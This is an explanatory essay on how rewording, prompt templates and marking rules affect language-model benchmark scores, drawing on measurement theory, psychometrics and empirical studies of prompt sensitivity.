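# Invariance under reformulation as a test of benchmark scores for language models

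## Benchmark scores and the problem of equivalent wordings

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and the scores also inform decisions about deployment and regulation. The model receives each question in a particular formulation, meaning its wording and layout, and nearly every question could have been formulated differently. Here is one question in three formulations.

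| Formulation | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest year? | A. Venus, B. Jupiter, C. Mercury, D. Mars |
| Paraphrase | Which planet in the Solar System takes the least time to complete one orbit of the Sun? | A. Venus, B. Jupiter, C. Mercury, D. Mars |
| New option labels | Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest year? | 1. Venus, 2. Jupiter, 3. Mercury, 4. Mars |

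The correct answer is Mercury each time. A paraphrase changes the words of a question, an instruction or an answer, while the last row keeps the words and swaps letters for numbers. Both are reformulations, which should leave the content of the question and its correct answer the same. Most people who can answer one version can answer all three, but a language model may get one right and another wrong. *The Wording Effect* (2026) points out that benchmark scores nevertheless come from one phrasing per problem.

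Even in this small example, the two wordings are not quite equivalent. The paraphrase explains what a year is, while the original requires the test-taker to know it, so a model might do better on the paraphrase because it is easier.

### From question to score

To produce a published score, the evaluator's software puts each question into a template, runs the model, finds the answer in the output, marks it, and averages the marks. Changing the wording or labels in the question or template can affect every later step. Marking can also involve its own wording.

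A benchmark's prompt template is the set of instructions, labels and layout that surrounds every question. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) prints two templates for ARC, a set of school science questions. One gives the question with the labels "Question" and "Answer", so the model has to answer without seeing the options. The other lists the options with their letters, following the layout of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Evaluators have used both templates and reported both results as ARC scores. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, warns that people who report scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, do not necessarily run the same version or set it up in the same way.

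A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator can use those probabilities directly or have the software build a written answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other methods involve chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The model computes the probabilities from the whole prompt, so a new word, a new label or even an extra space can change them.

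### Marking by probability

With log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing, and there is no answer to extract. The software takes each option in turn, computes how probable the model makes it as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. For a prompt x and an option a that consists of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the quantity is

log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

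A sum of this kind tends to favour short options, because each further token adds another negative number. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Mars" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "Mercury" is two tokens with −1.2 and −1.1. Mars has the higher sum, −2.0 against −2.3, but Mercury has the higher average per token, −1.15 against −2.0. Dividing by the number of tokens therefore changes the answer from wrong to right, although the model and its probabilities stay the same. Biderman and colleagues describe two other corrections. One divides by the option's length in bytes, which does not depend on how a particular model cuts text into tokens. The other subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that the score measures only the support the question adds.

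Scoring the letters A to D instead of the answer texts avoids most of the trouble with length. However, the software then compares the labels themselves, so changing the labels changes the strings it scores. A hybrid method shows the model lettered options and then scores the answer texts, so rewording an option changes both the prompt and the scored string.

Log-likelihood scoring suits weaker models and models not trained to follow instructions, because they may rank the right option highest without being able to write a usable answer. But it requires the model's probabilities, which many companies that sell access to their models withhold or restrict.

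### Marking written answers

When the model writes its answer freely, a person or a program has to find the answer in the text. "C", "Mercury" and "Mercury, which orbits the Sun in 88 days" are all correct responses to the original question. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers several rules for marking them. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes one that checks whether the response ends with the target answer. If the target is "Mercury", that rule would reject the response that mentions 88 days. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documents another rule, for multiple-choice questions, which assumes that the template labelled the options with letters. An evaluator who switched to numbers but kept that rule could mark correct answers wrong.

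A model judge, a second language model that marks the first one's answers, handles differences in wording better. In Inspect, the judge receives the answer and a criterion, which in UK AISI's example is that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. A judge with a similar criterion for Mercury would presumably accept all three responses above. But the judge works from a prompt too, so the wording of its instructions and of the criterion can also change the score.

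Biderman and colleagues describe a circularity that they call the Key Problem of language model evaluation. Marking free-form answers requires a way to tell when two sentences express the same content in different words, and the best automatic tools for that are language models, which are also what is being tested. Multiple-choice formats avoid the problem by restricting the possible answers. Expert human markers can judge equivalence themselves, but they are expensive and have their own biases. The same circularity arises when someone uses a model to paraphrase benchmark questions or to check that the paraphrases are faithful.

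### Averages and rankings

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions the model answers correctly. The official MMLU script averages over all questions, whereas averaging the 57 subject scores would give more weight to subjects with few questions. An average can also hide changes in individual answers. If paraphrasing a 1,000-question benchmark makes 30 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct, the share of correct answers stays the same, although 60 results have changed.

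Many readers care less about the score than about which model comes out ahead. A rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. If a rewording swaps only the top two models, five pairs keep their order and one switches, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's version, which uses differences in rank, gives 0.8 for the same swap, so it matters which formula a researcher used. Both formulas ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The correlation stays at 1 if all four models lose 20 points, but falls if two models a tenth of a point apart trade places.

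### Construct, reliability and validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a person's height, which a tape measure gives directly, with a language model's capabilities, which evaluators can only infer from its answers to questions. In psychological testing, an attribute that must be inferred this way, such as mathematical ability, is called a construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) analyze the benchmark GSM8K in these terms. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The wording of a problem belongs to the task, but Bean and colleagues also note that GSM8K's creators attribute the difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic. If reading is part of the construct, a model that fails on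 a reworded problem may have failed at something the test was supposed to measure.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. The investigator decides what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a replication is universally correct, and that the choice of which conditions may vary depends mainly on how the scores will be used. An evaluator who runs the same prompts twice and gets the same score has evidence of reliability across runs, but not across wordings.

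A score is valid to the degree that it supports the interpretation people place on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with very stable scores, whose questions came from a popular programming-tutorial site. The top models are exactly the ones that had the site in their training data. The scores are reproducible, but they reflect memory of particular solutions, so they do not show that the models can code.

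The Stanford textbook's chapter on reliability lists prompt format among the reasons why rankings change from run to run. Its chapter on validity lists sensitivity to prompts as construct-irrelevant variance, a systematic effect on scores from something other than the construct. An exercise at the end leaves students to argue over which it is. The answer probably depends on whether the effect is consistent. If different wordings raise and lower a model's score haphazardly, averaging over many wordings will reduce the problem. If one layout regularly helps one family of models, adding questions in that layout will only make a misleading result more precise.

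A benchmark score that changes with the wording of the prompt raises three questions. The first is whether the score measures the model or only its response to one particular wording. The second is what must stay the same for a result to count as a measurement. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, offers formal answers based on the concepts of true score and measurement invariance. The third is whether the variation is itself a property of the model that should be measured separately. Such a measure would be useful to people who use these models, because they word their requests differently from benchmark prompts.

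### Where a shift can come from

Suppose a model gets the original planet question right but one of the other versions wrong. There are four possible explanations, and an evaluator can check for each separately.

The marking rule may cause a shift in scores between wordings, for example when it accepts only letters and the model answers with numbers. The evaluator can check this by keeping the model's outputs and marking them again, by hand or with another rule. If the shift disappears, it came from the marking rather than the answers.

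The reformulation may have changed the meaning. If the question is rewritten as "Which planet goes round fastest?", Jupiter becomes a defensible answer, because it spins faster than any other planet. A model that switches to Jupiter has interpreted the new wording reasonably. *The Wording Effect* checks that the correct answer stays the same in every variation, whether the variation changes the wording, the names of the entities, the tone and context, or the organisation of the sentences. That is a sensible minimum, but questions with the same correct answer can still differ in difficulty, as the planet paraphrase shows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that prompt variants measure the same construct only if they hold constant the task or rubric, the benchmark content inserted in the prompt, the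 answer format, the level of reasoning and the mode of scoring. Read strictly, this would rule out the numbered options, since they change the answer format.

Chance may also explain why a model's answers to two equivalent wordings differ. At any temperature above zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and greedy decoding does not entirely remove this variation because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates chance from wording by measuring, under identical sampling settings, how often two answers differ in correctness when the wording is the same and when it is changed to an equivalent one. Only the amount by which the second rate exceeds the first counts as an effect of wording.

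The error bars reported with some scores usually don't show how much those scores depend on wording. By default, the LM Evaluation Harness estimates how much a score would vary with a new sample of similar questions, not with the same questions reworded. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, is unusually explicit about this limit. It distinguishes variation due to the choice of questions, repeated runs, and the prompt or scoring method, and states that its own intervals cover only the first. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

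If the marking is sound, the versions are equivalent and the difference is larger than reruns produce, the remaining explanation is that the model responds to the wording. Sensitivity to wording, the degree to which a model's success on a question changes across formulations, is then a property of the model. Whether it is also an error in the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone testing whether a model has stored the length of Mercury's year may treat a failure on the paraphrase as a nuisance and average it away, but that failure is part of the result for someone testing whether the model will answer people who ask in their own words.

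## What theories of measurement require to stay the same

Scientists often test whether a result reflects the thing they measured, or only their method, by changing part of the procedure and seeing whether the result stays the same. Theories of measurement differ over what to change and what should stay the same. The table lists four requirements that are easy to confuse when asking whether a benchmark score should stay the same after the benchmark is reworded.

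| Requirement | What changes | What must stay the same | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to scale | The unit or zero point of the numbers | Whether a statement about the quantity is true | Success expressed as a percentage, as odds or in another form |
| Agreement of instruments | The instrument | The value found for one object | The formulation is part of the instrument, and the model is the object |
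| Measurement invariance | The group a test-taker belongs to | The distribution of scores at each level of ability | Models are the test-takers, and the groups might be families of models |
| Objectivity | The observer's standpoint or description | The fact described | The evaluator chooses among equivalent formulations |

### Changes of scale

Starting in 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, but its members never agreed on what measurement was. The psychologist Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by counting any assignment of numerals by rule as measurement, then asking which changes to the numbers would lose no information. The hardness scale for minerals gives only an order, so any change that preserves the order loses no information. Celsius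 temperatures also show which differences are equal, and the only changes that preserve this information are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit. Lengths also have a true zero, so they can only be multiplied by a positive number, as in converting inches to feet.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if no permissible change of scale changes whether it is true. For example, 60 °C is numerically twice 30 °C, but in kelvin, which starts at absolute zero, the same temperatures are 333.15 and 303.15, a ratio of only 1.10. "Twice as hot" is therefore meaningless for Celsius readings. Comparisons of differences remain meaningful, because the step from 30 to 60 °C is twice the step from 30 to 45 °C on either scale.

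Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave this approach its standard form in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). They treat measurement as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. For example, "longer than" among rods maps to "greater than" among numbers. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this to AI systems with the relation "is at least as capable as". If model A beats model B on one wording of a benchmark and loses to it on another, that relation is not well defined until the evaluator picks a wording or a rule for combining several.

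The share of questions a model answers correctly is one count divided by another, so it needs no unit, but it is harder to justify as a scale of ability. Suppose a rewording lowers one model's score from 60% to 50% and another's from 96% to 90%. In percentage points, the weaker model lost more, 10 against 6. In odds (correct answers per wrong one), the weaker model fell from 1.5 to 1 and the stronger from 24 to 9, so the stronger model had the larger proportional loss. Which model is more sensitive to wording therefore depends on the scale, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which scale tracks ability.

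Rewording a question, however, differs from changing a scale because the model has to answer again, whereas converting Celsius to kelvin requires no new temperature reading. A score can therefore change with the wording without breaking any rule about scales.

### Agreement between instruments

A reworded question is more like a second thermometer. Early thermometer makers marked 0 and 100 degrees at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between evenly. Since liquids expand unevenly, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between those two points. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce readings from *Inventing Temperature*, a history by the philosopher Hasok Chang. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 °C and a water thermometer read 26 °C.

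Nobody could check these readings against the true temperature without a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault applied a weaker test by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C. An evaluator who can't observe a model's true mathematical ability directly can apply Regnault's test by checking whether the model gets the same score on a mathematics test and a paraphrased version of it.

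Psychologists ask for more than this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as combining a trait with a method, both of which affect the scores. They place reliability and validity on a continuum. Agreement between two measurements of a trait by very similar methods is evidence of reliability, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test for the same traits. The method mattered far more than the trait, since peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with the association test's measure of courtesy.

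Two paraphrases of a multiple-choice question are very similar methods, so their agreement is more evidence of reliability than of validity. Asking the model to write a solution, or to use the same knowledge in a practical task, would test validity better. Campbell and Fiske also point out that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. One psychologist may want to remove the effect of people's habit of agreeing with questionnaire items regardless of content, while another may want to study that habit. Sensitivity to wording can likewise be treated as a source of error or as the trait being measured.

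Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they could not all fail for the same reason. The philosopher Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. If three procedures each have an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail only once in a thousand times. But Wimsatt warns of illusory robustness, which arises when people wrongly assume independence. Ten paraphrases of one benchmark question share a topic and an answer key, and if one language model wrote them all, they probably share habits of phrasing too. Agreement across them is much weaker evidence than agreement across ten separately written questions. Disagreement is also useful, because Wimsatt's robustness analysis includes working out where a result stops holding and why.

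The comparison with thermometers is limited because a cup of water has a temperature before anyone measures it, whereas a language model has no answer to the planet question until it receives a prompt. The formulation is therefore both part of the instrument and one of the conditions under which the model acts. If two formulations give different scores, one may be a bad instrument, or both may correctly record how the model behaves under different conditions.

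### True scores and sources of error

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical theory of mental tests, writes an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average score expected over repeated or parallel versions of the test, so the error averages zero by definition. Reliability is the variance of true scores across test-takers divided by the variance of observed scores. Psychologists devised the theory for people, but with people the repetitions are mostly hypothetical, because someone who has seen a question remembers it. The theory fits language models better in this respect, because an evaluator can give a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts.

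A model's true score depends on what counts as a repetition of the test, which the theory leaves the evaluator to decide. Suppose a model scores 70% with one prompt template and 60% with another, and reruns barely change either figure. If a repetition means running the same prompts again, the model has two true scores, 70% and 60%, each measured with almost no error. If it means drawing one of the two templates at random, the model has one true score, 65%, and using either template alone gives an error of five points.

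Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, makes that decision explicit and splits the error by source. Take several models that all answer the same Q questions in the same W templates. For a comparison between models, the error variance of a model's average score is

V(model × template)/W + V(model × question)/Q + V(residual)/(W × Q)

V(model × template) is large if some templates help some models more than others. A template that lowers every model's score by five points does not increase this term, because the gaps between models stay the same. The drop would still matter to a regulator who asked whether a model had passed 80%.

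The formula shows why adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the template. Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 100 for real differences between models, 25 for model × template, and 1,000 each for model × question and the residual. If an evaluator collects 5,000 answers per model by asking 5,000 questions in one template, the error variance is 25 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 25.4, and real differences make up 100/125.4, or 0.80, of the variance in scores. If the evaluator instead asks each of 1,000 questions in five templates, the number of answers is the same, but the error variance falls to 5 + 1 + 0.2 = 6.2 and the share rises to 0.94.

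Unlike a template, a paraphrase is usually specific to one question, so the effects of paraphrasing tend to cancel over many questions unless the paraphraser changes every question in the same direction, for example by making it longer. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator drew the wordings at random from a larger set. In practice, evaluators use a handful of templates that someone happened to write, and nobody has a list of all acceptable wordings to draw from. The result therefore applies to wordings like the ones tested, and evaluators have to judge which other wordings are similar enough.

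### Equal ability, equal scores

A test can be reliable and still unfair to some of the people who take it. Suppose a mathematics problem relies on the rules of cricket. Pupils who don't know the game will do worse on it than other pupils who are equally good at mathematics. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. In a form that goes back to the psychometricians Gideon Mellenbergh and William Meredith, it reads

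f(Y | ability, group) = f(Y | ability)

Here Y is the score and f is its probability distribution. Among test-takers of the same ability, the distribution of scores should not depend on group. Groups can still have different average scores, provided that the difference comes from ability.

For language models, the groups might be families of models from different developers. If one developer trained its models on thousands of questions with options labelled A to D, those models might do better in that layout than equally knowledgeable models from elsewhere, which would violate the condition. A paraphrase that made the question slightly harder for every model would not violate it, provided that models of equal ability still had the same chance of answering correctly. Measurement invariance can therefore hold, and the comparison can be fair, even if every model is sensitive to wording.

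Psychometricians who infer ability from patterns in the answers fit a statistical model to each group and check, step by step, whether the groups can share more of its parameters. They first check which questions go together, then how strongly each question reflects the ability, how high people of equal ability score on it, and how much random variation remains. This takes many test-takers in each group. An evaluator may have only a few dozen language models, and many of them are variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of people would. This makes invariance harder to test between language models than between groups of people.

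Some social scientists doubt that failing these tests is as serious as psychometricians suppose. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argue that when a group's average lies near the end of a scale, its members' scores have little room to vary. That lowers the correlations the tests rely on, so a useful measure can fail. They would rather check whether a measure predicts other differences between groups. Defenders of the tests answer that such predictions already assume comparable scores. The dispute also matters for benchmarks, because strong models often score close to 100%, which could leave their scores little room to vary.

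The Danish statistician Georg Rasch wanted comparisons between people not to depend on which questions they answered. The Rasch model, which he published in 1960, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

P is the probability of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. When two people answer the same question, their log-odds differ by the difference in their abilities, θ₁ − θ₂, because the difficulty cancels out. If their abilities are 2 and 1, they succeed with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73 on a question of difficulty 0, and 0.50 and 0.27 on a question of difficulty 2. The gap between their probabilities grows from 15 to 23 percentage points, while the gap in log-odds stays at 1.

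If the Rasch model held for language models, a paraphrase could make a question harder without changing how the models compare, because it would raise the question's difficulty, b, by the same amount for all of them. Evaluators would then have a reason to compare losses in log-odds rather than percentage points. A paraphrase that hurts one language model and helps another violates the Rasch model, because no single difficulty fits both.

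A good fit between a psychometric model and the data does not determine which attribute a questionnaire measures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on measurement. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometricians simply assume that mental attributes are quantities. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that fitting such a model tests the assumption indirectly, since the data could have contradicted it. The assumption is at least as doubtful for language models. Developers can train a model on one narrow subject, so which of two models has more "mathematical ability" may depend on the topic.

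### Objectivity and equivalent descriptions

A more general idea links invariance to what is real. Two surveyors who draw their maps with north pointing in different directions will give a church and a bridge different coordinates but calculate the same distance between them, because the distance depends only on the landscape. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in *Symmetry* (1952) that objectivity means invariance under the group of transformations that preserve the structure in question. Robert Nozick developed this idea in *Invariances* (2001), arguing that a fact is more objective if it stays the same under a wider range of transformations. Decision theorists impose a related condition, that choices should not change with how the options are described.

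On this view, the objective part of a language model's performance is whatever stays the same when the evaluator swaps one equivalent formulation for another. Reformulations lack the structure that makes this idea precise in geometry, where the permitted transformations form a group, so two permitted changes in a row always make another permitted change. With paraphrases, small shifts in meaning can add up to a different question. One can go from "Which planet has the shortest year?" to "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?", then to "Which planet goes round the Sun fastest?" and finally to "Which planet goes round fastest?". Each step seems to preserve the meaning, but the last question could also be answered with Jupiter, the fastest-spinning planet. Physical measurement has a version of the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on measurement points out that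 approximate equality is not transitive, so a chain of nearly equal lengths can end far from where it began.

Someone therefore has to decide, without help from geometry, which reformulations count as equivalent, and has to do so before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, an evaluator could reject every paraphrase on which the model did badly, and would learn nothing from the perfect invariance that resulted.

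### One quantity or several

All four requirements assume that there is one thing to measure. The physicist Percy Bridgman questioned that assumption in 1927. Bridgman had created pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and had to invent new ways of measuring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts how Bridgman came to believe that a concept means only the operations used to measure it. Length measured by ruler and length measured by light signals are then two concepts, and strictly they should have two names. Any detail of the operation might matter. Bridgman asked whether someone measuring a moving streetcar should run and jump on from behind or let the car pick them up in front, and answered that only an experiment could settle the question.

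Under this view, known as operationalism, ARC with visible answer options and ARC without them measure different quantities. Each wording of a question would also measure a different quantity. Scores that differed between wordings would not conflict, just as a person's height does not conflict with their weight, and sensitivity to wording could not be an error.

Critics found this unacceptable. Carl Hempel objected that it would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines its own concept, it is automatically valid, so nobody can question its validity. Realists add that scientists try to reduce measurement error, which makes little sense unless there is a true value that a measurement can miss. These objections are strong for benchmarks, because hardly anyone wants to know how a model does on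 one exact string of characters. Developers who advertise a mathematics score expect customers to draw conclusions about other mathematics problems.

Bridgman's practical advice still holds despite the criticism. He accepted a single name for two procedures if their results agreed, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. Anyone who claims that two procedures measure the same thing has the burden of proof, so an evaluator who calls two templates "the same benchmark" has to support that claim by comparing their scores.

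Perrier argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose, a position close to Bridgman's. But Perrier also wants results that researchers can compare, and proposes a formal theory that would combine the mapping approach of Krantz and colleagues with statistics, psychometrics and metrology, the science of physical standards. The theory would use different methods for hardware and for behaviour, and would specify the transformations under which a comparison between systems keeps its meaning. So far Perrier has only outlined this theory, and the outline does not list such transformations for questions in ordinary language. A list of them would answer much of the question about paraphrases.

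### Whether a capability can depend on wording

A property can belong to something even if its measured value changes with the conditions. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest. The property of the water is the whole relation between pressure and boiling temperature, and a single figure is shorthand that leaves out the pressure. This is a counterexample to the argument people sometimes make that a capability cannot belong to a model if the model's success varies with the wording.

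Just as water's boiling point varies with pressure, a language model's success varies with the formulation an evaluator uses, while its parameters stay the same. The pattern of success across formulations, including the dips, is a property of the model. This comparison does not justify quoting one score without its conditions. Physicists can calculate the boiling point at a new pressure from a known law, but no known law predicts a model's score from the wording, so for now evaluators have to test each wording or a sample of them.

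A boiling point is a disposition, a property that consists in what something would do under certain conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions must be intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on the thing itself. David Lewis held that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Jennifer McKitrick, in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), argued that some dispositions depend on surroundings. A key loses the power to open a certain door when someone changes the lock, although the key is unchanged. A defender of Lewis can reply that the key keeps the power to open locks of the old shape, and that this was always its real disposition.

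The argument from wording fails on either view. A new prompt changes the conditions in which the model acts, as lower pressure changes the conditions in which water is heated, without changing what the model would do in given conditions. McKitrick's kind of case does arise for AI systems when, for example, a model that answers questions about today's news through a search engine loses that power because the search engine goes down.

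People use the word "capability" in two senses, which adds to the confusion. An intrinsic capability is something inside the model, such as a stored fact or a learned procedure, whether or not a given prompt brings it out. A dispositional capability is something the model can do under stated conditions. A model that stores the length of Mercury's year but retrieves it for only half of all phrasings has the intrinsic capability, but whether it has the dispositional one depends on which phrasings the conditions include.

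*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Reliability requires success over a range of circumstances, so success on one lucky phrasing is not enough. The condition about trying means that some failures don't count against the capability. If a model refuses a chemistry question because the wording sounds dangerous, but answers a reworded version correctly, the refusal is poor evidence that the model cannot do chemistry. If the model attempts both versions and gets one wrong, the error does count.

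The account's usefulness depends on how well an evaluator can tell whether a model tried. Without an independent test, a developer could attribute every failure to the model's not having tried. People show effort in many ways apart from success. For a language model, an evaluator might check whether the output addresses the task at all, but a confused answer to a badly worded question can be hard to distinguish from an attempt at a different question.

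### Stable scores that are wrong

Invariance is also not enough to make a measurement correct. Regnault had shown that air thermometers agreed with one another, but they could all have departed from the true temperature in the same way. Benchmarks can easily have the same problem. If the answer key for the planet question wrongly lists Venus, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong on every paraphrase. A model that always picks the longest option will keep its score under any rewording that leaves the options unchanged. A scoring rule that gave every model 50% would be perfectly invariant but would measure nothing.

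Campbell and Fiske therefore required a measure to correlate strongly with other measures of the same trait and more weakly with measures of different traits. Wimsatt reads the second requirement as a guard against results that stay the same only because the test is insensitive to what it is supposed to detect. The classic failure is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, whose validity R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. In data that Campbell and Fiske rearranged, three of its subtests had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of a different kind, taken from a test of general mental alertness. The three subtests were somewhat related, but there was no sign that they measured anything separate from general intelligence.

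A reasoning benchmark could pass every paraphrase check and still fail to distinguish reasoning from factual recall, if its scores correlated with those on a recall test as strongly as with those on other reasoning tests. More paraphrases would not expose the problem, because each one would have the same problem. Finding it requires a different kind of test, or evidence of how the model performs on real work that needs reasoning.

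## Prompt templates and the rule for marking answers

Much of the concern that wording affects benchmark scores goes back to two studies of prompt templates, from 2023 and 2024. Both found that small changes to a template could move a model's score by tens of percentage points. In 2025 a third group of researchers repeated the exercise but marked the answers differently, and most of the variation disappeared.

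### Changing the format and the instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the format of each template but not its words. They wrote a grammar that treats a template as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar allows changes to separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random and kept the same solved examples at the start of the prompt.

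Their measure of sensitivity, the spread, is a model's highest score on a task across formats minus its lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points, but LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, had a spread as high as 76. In one case, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. That task had four possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 25%, and the format with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. Larger models still had large spreads, as did models trained to follow instructions. No format was best for every model. When one format beat another for LLaMA-2-7B, it also did for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance.

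A spread can only grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies tried similar numbers of formats.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase existing instructions and write new ones from its own descriptions of the tasks. An annotator then removed the paraphrases that no longer fitted the task, which left an average of 240 per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder tasks. Each paraphrase was the template for 100 questions.

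The models' rankings changed along with their scores. Kendall's W measures how closely a set of rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another, but Mizrahi and colleagues chose those two paraphrases because their rankings agreed least.

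Both studies already contained signs that the marking contributed to these effects. Sclar and colleagues mostly used log-likelihood scoring. When they instead required the model's written output to begin with the exact answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Formats with low accuracy were often those in which the model had written no valid answer. In the *State of What Art?* experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to say which of two words was longer, and putting quotation marks around the words raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%. Since guessing would give about 50%, the 4% score probably means that the marking script was rejecting correct answers.

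### Marking with a model judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested directly how much of the sensitivity came from the marking. They used seven models trained to follow instructions, of which four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce 12 templates for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and 12 for each of the three benchmarks with free-form answers. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels and way of asking for the answer. For example, one asks for a sentence beginning "I have chosen option", and another ends with "Response:".

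The researchers scored the models with a conventional rule, which depended on the benchmark, and with a model judge. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional rule was log-likelihood scoring, which they could apply only to the open models. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, it was word overlap with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, software extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, had no conventional rule. For the model judge, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and used it to judge whether the two answers matched.

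The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, and the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The table gives the Spearman correlation between model rankings under each pair of templates, averaged over the pairs, using the same models for both methods. The last column comes from human markers, who checked a sample of answers from one model per benchmark.

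| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Log-likelihood | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Log-likelihood | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Log-likelihood | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | Mathematical equivalence | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
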